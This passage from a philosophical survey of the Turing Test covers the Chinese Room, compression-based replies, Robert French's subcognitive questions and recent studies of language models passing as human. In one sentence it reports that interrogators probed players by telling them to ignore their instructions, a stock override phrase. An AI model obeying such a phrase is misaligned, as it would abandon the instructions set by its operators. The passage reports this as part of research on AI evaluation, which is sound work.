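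Language models make this doubt less convincing. They have passed short typed tests without bodies, so a system can pass the typed test without being able to pass T3, at least when the typed test is easy. Harnad's guess might still hold for a test that lasts a lifetime of letters. He points out that a pen pal might enclose a blue object and ask about it, which a computer without sensors couldn't answer. But a camera might be enough for that, and T3 requires much more.

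### Rulebooks that generalise

Oppy and Dowe's other reply is that if the room's core is a giant look-up table, it may differ in an important way from actual computers, which don't work like that. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) makes the same distinction, between a rulebook that stores a separate response for each context and a compact procedure that reuses a few rules. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the bolder view that an exponentially large table would not be conscious or intelligent, but an efficient program with exactly the same behaviour would be. He finds the idea extremely interesting because it would give a distinction from computer science "*metaphysical* significance".

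Dowe's requirement of a compressed representation is an answer of this kind, and it is older than the encyclopedia entry. Dowe and Hajek proposed adding it to the test in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997), and described it as "non-behavioural" in the title of their 1998 version. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that the idea was to add problems of inductive inference, in which one has to find the pattern behind some examples. In a related test of Hernández-Orallo's, the subject has to say what follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). One aim was to "completely dismiss" the Chinese Room. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that the proposal forced the subject to learn.

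Compression is relevant because anyone who finds the pattern in a series can store the rule instead of the whole series. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) concludes that if two programs give the same results, the more compressed one is more intelligent. Comparing programs this way is clearly non-behavioural. However, solving a series is behaviour, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves qualify the label "non-behavioural" with "arguably".

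The requirement excludes Block's table but not Searle's room. Searle never said his rulebook was a table, and Schank's programs were not tables. Searle says his argument covers whatever formal principles one puts into the computer. The man could follow rules for finding patterns, write down the results and use them later, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to close this gap by defining what it is to know something. Choi first argues that a finite rulebook can't contain a table for arithmetic, because a Chinese speaker could ask about any of infinitely many sums. (In an hour the speaker could ask only finitely many, so for an actual test it is the table's size that rules it out.) The rulebook must therefore have a method that works for sums nobody listed. Choi then defines the "intelligence density" of a system $S$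 as

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)},$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce and $C(S)$ is the length of its full description. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries, and its density is about 0.0002. A multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density keeps rising. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its correct outputs can increase without limit while its description stays fixed.

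For a neural network, Choi counts the total size of its stored numbers as the description. That size doesn't grow when a language model answers more questions, so a model that kept giving correct and independent answers would count as knowing its subject. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) presents the opposing case, giving Searle's room as an argument that ChatGPT would not show thought and understanding by passing the Turing Test, because mimicry can be quite convincing. Searle's argument still applies even though a model learns its numbers instead of getting rules from a programmer, because once training is over, a person could in principle do the model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what any of the words meant.

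Choi's definition doesn't settle this disagreement. Searle would accept that a calculator gets sums right, including ones nobody stored in it, but says it has no idea that "4" means 4. Choi claims only that knowing requires nothing more than the right procedure where we can specify what counts as a correct answer, and leaves the origin of intentionality for separate work. An interrogator can test for Choi's kind of knowing by asking new questions, but if Searle is right, no further questions could show whether a computer understands its answers.

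## Robert French's subcognitive questions and the machines that now pass

Unlike Searle, who thought a computer could pass the Turing Test without understanding anything, the cognitive scientist Robert French thought that anything that passed would have to be intelligent. But he thought no computer was likely to pass. In Oppy and Dowe's terms, he accepted the Turing Test Claim and attacked the Thinking Machine Claim. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could answer an interrogator's questions as people do.

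French illustrates his complaint with a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, since clouds stay up without flying, and penguins have wings and feathers but don't fly. So they invent a Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, try any experiment they like, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers reply, correctly, that failing the test doesn't prove something can't fly. But if only the local seagulls ever pass, nobody will learn much about flight in general.

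French concludes that passing the Turing Test would guarantee "culturally-oriented human intelligence". Oppy and Dowe point out that anything with that kind of intelligence is intelligent, so he can't be denying that passing is sufficient for intelligence. They take him to mean that this sufficient condition is uninteresting because no machine will ever meet it. That reading fits his paper, and it makes his case depend on whether machines would fail the test.

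### The interrogator who polls people first

French calls a question subcognitive if its answer reveals the unconscious associations that people build up by living a human life. His interrogator tries her questions on other people before the test. French assumes that the interrogator, the human player and the people questioned beforehand share a culture, and that the machine pretends to belong to it.

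One of the interrogator's questions is a timing task. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, she measures people's average recognition times for a set of words and non-words. She then gives both players the same task and identifies the one whose times are closer to the averages as the human. To match them, a machine would need to represent how strongly each concept calls up every other in people's minds. French thinks virtually the only way to get this right is to have had the experiences people have had.

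Someone might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so French also offers rating games. On a scale from 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star? "Flugblogs" sounds awful because it brings to mind "thug", "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" contains "ugly" too, but for a teddy bear the associations with "snugly" and "cuddly" are stronger. A machine can't look these words up, because French invented them. Another game uses ordinary words and asks players to rate pens as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows or dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but French would rate them about 4.

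In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) describes the procedure more fully. The interrogator puts a long list of questions to a large random sample of people, and their answers make up a "human subcognitive profile". The interrogator then judges the player whose answers are statistically closest to the profile to be the human. French adds small experiments on the body. If you press your palms together and fold down your two middle fingers, you can't separate your ring fingers. Everyone he asked agreed that a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like a foot waking up after being asleep.

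French doesn't think banning such questions could save the test. Any good question about categories, analogies or jokes draws on the same associations, and so does a question in Turing's paper about the wording of a Shakespeare sonnet.

### Oppy and Dowe's replies

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Oppy and Dowe answer the timing task by pointing out that Turing put the players in separate rooms to hide irrelevant differences. So if an interrogator can still measure reaction times, the organisers can change the set-up to prevent it. This seems right, since a random delay before each reply would be enough, and nobody would think the test had lost anything important. But the same remedy won't work for the rating games, where the evidence is in the content of the answers.

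Oppy and Dowe doubt that people agree on the ratings as much as French supposes. At least one of them thinks "Flugly" would be an entirely inappropriate name for a teddy bear, because it reminds him of "fugly", a slang word at the university college they both attended. At least one thinks young children would be delighted to eat Flugblogs. Whether pens make better weapons than grand pianos make wheelbarrows may depend on whether the piano has wheels and whether the opponent has a sub-machine gun.

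French can allow for a few unusual opinions, since he compares averages over fifty to a hundred questions. Disagreement causes him a different problem. Suppose people's ratings typically lie two points away from the average. A machine whose ratings were always within one point of it would then be closer to the profile than almost any real person, and French's rule would pick the machine as the human. To win, it would only need a fairly good idea of what people say on average. (The interrogator could respond by distrusting any player who seems too typical.)

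Oppy and Dowe also say that few interrogators would think of such questions. This point matters for Turing's forecast, which was about average interrogators, but it helps them less with the Turing Test Claim, because they hold that a pass is strong evidence only if the interrogators are skilled.

In their best reply, Oppy and Dowe see no clear reason why a machine trained to use language couldn't acquire the same associations as a child. Turing expected people to train machines somewhat as they teach children, but French had mostly considered programmers who put the associations in by hand.

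### Flugly on the web

Peter Turney, a computer scientist at the National Research Council of Canada, had already tried to get the associations from text. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agrees with French that an intelligent machine could fail the test, but denies that a machine needs a body to answer French's questions. His program used the search engine AltaVista to count how often words occurred together in about 350 million web pages. It measured the association between two words $x$ and $y$ by their "pointwise mutual information",

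$$\log_2 \frac{p(x \,\&\, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is zero if they occur together only as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. When one compares several choices of $y$ for the same $x$, neither the logarithm nor $p(x)$ affects the ranking. Turney therefore used the simpler score $p(x \,\&\, y)/p(y)$, which is roughly the share of pages containing $y$ that also contain $x$.

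AltaVista couldn't search for words that sounded like "Flugly", so Turney searched for words that began with "Flu". His score for the actress was

$$\frac{\text{hits}((\textit{actress}\ \text{NEAR}\ \textit{Flu*})\ \text{AND}\ \textit{glamorous})}{\text{hits}(\textit{actress}\ \text{AND}\ \textit{glamorous})},$$

where NEAR means within ten words. He used "movie" in place of "glamorous" for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film, and "teddy" for the bear. To avoid adjusting the method until it gave the answers he wanted, he fixed it beforehand and allowed himself one try. The lowest score became a rating of 1, the highest became 10, and the other fell in proportion between them.

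| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word near the noun | All pages with the noun and context word | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| An accountant in a W.C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

French had ranked the three in the same order. But the single page for the actress was about a milk advertisement, and matched because of "Fluid". The pages about bears presumably matched mostly because of "Fluffy", which has some justification, since French himself had said that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear partly because it brings "fluffy" to mind. A more serious weakness is that Turney's scale always gives one option a 10, even if all the options are terrible. His only evidence that the answers were human-like was an informal survey, and he admitted that a proper one would have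 been more persuasive.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on new questions. They asked 26 undergraduates in Oregon to rate lawyers as various things, including kangaroos, and the highest ratings went to slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program gave "slimeballs" its lowest rating, 1.06, just below "kangaroos" at 1.17. French and Labiouse then had it rate twenty common first names for a father and, separately, for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, and "John" was rated best for both, because pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too. They also noted that an actress called Fluviana would have got the same score as one called Flugly.

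These results show that Turney's program imitated a person poorly, but not that the associations are missing from the text. Anyone who reads enough text can work out that mothers are seldom called John. The program missed this because it only counted which words were close together. French and Labiouse thought better methods of the same kind would "most likely" never supply the missing context. Language models have made this look much too pessimistic. They also learn mainly from which words occur together, but they take account of word order and long stretches of context.

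French and Labiouse had another argument, which would also apply to a better program. A clever interrogator could try all her questions on the program before the test and keep only those it failed to answer as people do. She could then identify the program as long as any questions remained.

However, the same method would also make people fail the test. Suppose the interrogator knew that the human player would be whichever of Oppy and Dowe dislikes "Flugly". If she tested him beforehand and kept only the questions on which he disagreed with most people, he would seem less human than many programs. Choosing questions this way lets her recognise a player she has already studied, but she learns little about whether that player's associations are broadly human.

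French (2012) softened this position. He thought it reasonable to assume that computers with enough data about people's lives could answer many questions about reactions and feelings that had once seemed beyond them. He still thought that they would fail on questions about the body. Even if somebody had described the ring-finger experiment online, there would be thousands of other such quirks to ask about. He was convinced that no machine would pass "in the foreseeable future", and recommended giving up the test and building computers that are interesting to talk to without pretending to be human.

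### Language models in live tests

Thirteen years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that a machine had passed a three-player test like Turing's. A version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some of the language models had only a brief instruction to seem human. Others also had the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

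The study covers 1,023 games. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
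| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. They were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. They usually caught ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing, but that 1960s program still fooled them in nearly a quarter of its games. The persona also made the machine's task easier, because a teenager who answers in five words gives an interrogator much less to work with than Block's Aunt Bertha would.

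The interrogators mostly made small talk. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most effective approaches were saying something strange and trying a standard trick, such as telling the player to ignore its instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which is a problem for French, who expected machines to fail on them. But a player asked to describe an experience can choose an easy one, and an interrogator who hasn't polled people has nothing to compare the answer with.

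Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it would have had much less Finnish than English text to learn from. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and each judge asked both players at least three questions. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Guessing would produce about the same result, but the sample is small. Leaving out the undecided verdicts, the results are compatible with a true success rate between about 35 and 68 per cent.

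The Finnish judges often went wrong by trusting colloquial language. They took it as a sign of a human author in 23 rounds and were right in only 2. In 14 rounds they relied on signs that a player had a body or was in a real place, and were right half the time. Fourteen rounds are too few to settle anything, but the result gives French no support.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, set a machine the harder task of imitating one particular person. They gave a language model access to ten years of one author's messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues then talked to both, and 13 correctly identified the author. With so few rounds, this doesn't differ significantly from chance. The game also gives the players a topic to discuss, partly to discourage questions such as what the interrogator gave them for their last birthday.

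### Trials in which people did better

Machines have done poorly in some trials. Jones and Bergen report that in earlier three-player tests with older models, interrogators spotted the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), by Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck, reports one of these tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. The people only sometimes mistook the models for humans.

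A 2025 test among rock climbers comes closest to what French predicted. Segersven and Henttonen report that the model got the facts and slang of climbing right, but its answers about experiences such as fear were unconvincing. Climbers know fear on a rock face firsthand, so they can judge such answers better than a stranger making small talk. Specialist questions about bodily experience may therefore still expose a machine when general ones don't.

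The machines' text also still differs from people's in ways that most interrogators miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of the longer conversations from Jones and Bergen's study. The original human judges had been right about 55 per cent of the time on these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 89 per cent of the time, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. People still did better than chance at telling GPT-5's answers from a person's, though they found this harder than with GPT-4. GPT-5 was much better than people at the same task. Its own answers had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's, although nobody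 had told it to imitate a person.

So French was right that a sufficiently well-equipped interrogator can detect differences that ordinary questioning misses. But he did not have punctuation and typing errors in mind, and they are no evidence that the machine lacks a human's associations.

### What remains of French's prediction

In 1990 French predicted that any reasonable set of questions would contain subcognitive ones, and that enough of these would expose the computer. This prediction has failed for short tests with ordinary interrogators. GPT-4.5 has never had experiences such as falling off a bicycle, yet students picked it as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games. French can reply that five minutes of small talk isn't enough, and his 2000 paper makes the prediction only for a "rigorously administered" test. Without this reply, he would have to accept that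 GPT-4.5 is intelligent, because he holds that anything that passes the test is intelligent.

Oppy and Dowe's claims have held up better than French's, but not completely. Their suggestion that a machine might learn the associations now looks good, although language models learned from text and not as children do. They were probably also right that GPT-3 was not close to passing, given how badly some later models did. They wondered whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 might pass once someone linked it to perception and behaviour, but GPT-4.5 passed a short test without any such link.

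None of the interrogators in these tests used French's polling method. The Finnish judges and Jones and Bergen's interrogators made up their own questions and had no profile to compare the answers with. The method would be easy to try. A few hundred people could rate a hundred made-up names and odd pairings, and an interrogator could then put the same list to a person and a language model. The questions would have to be new, because French's examples and the answers he expected have been in print for decades.
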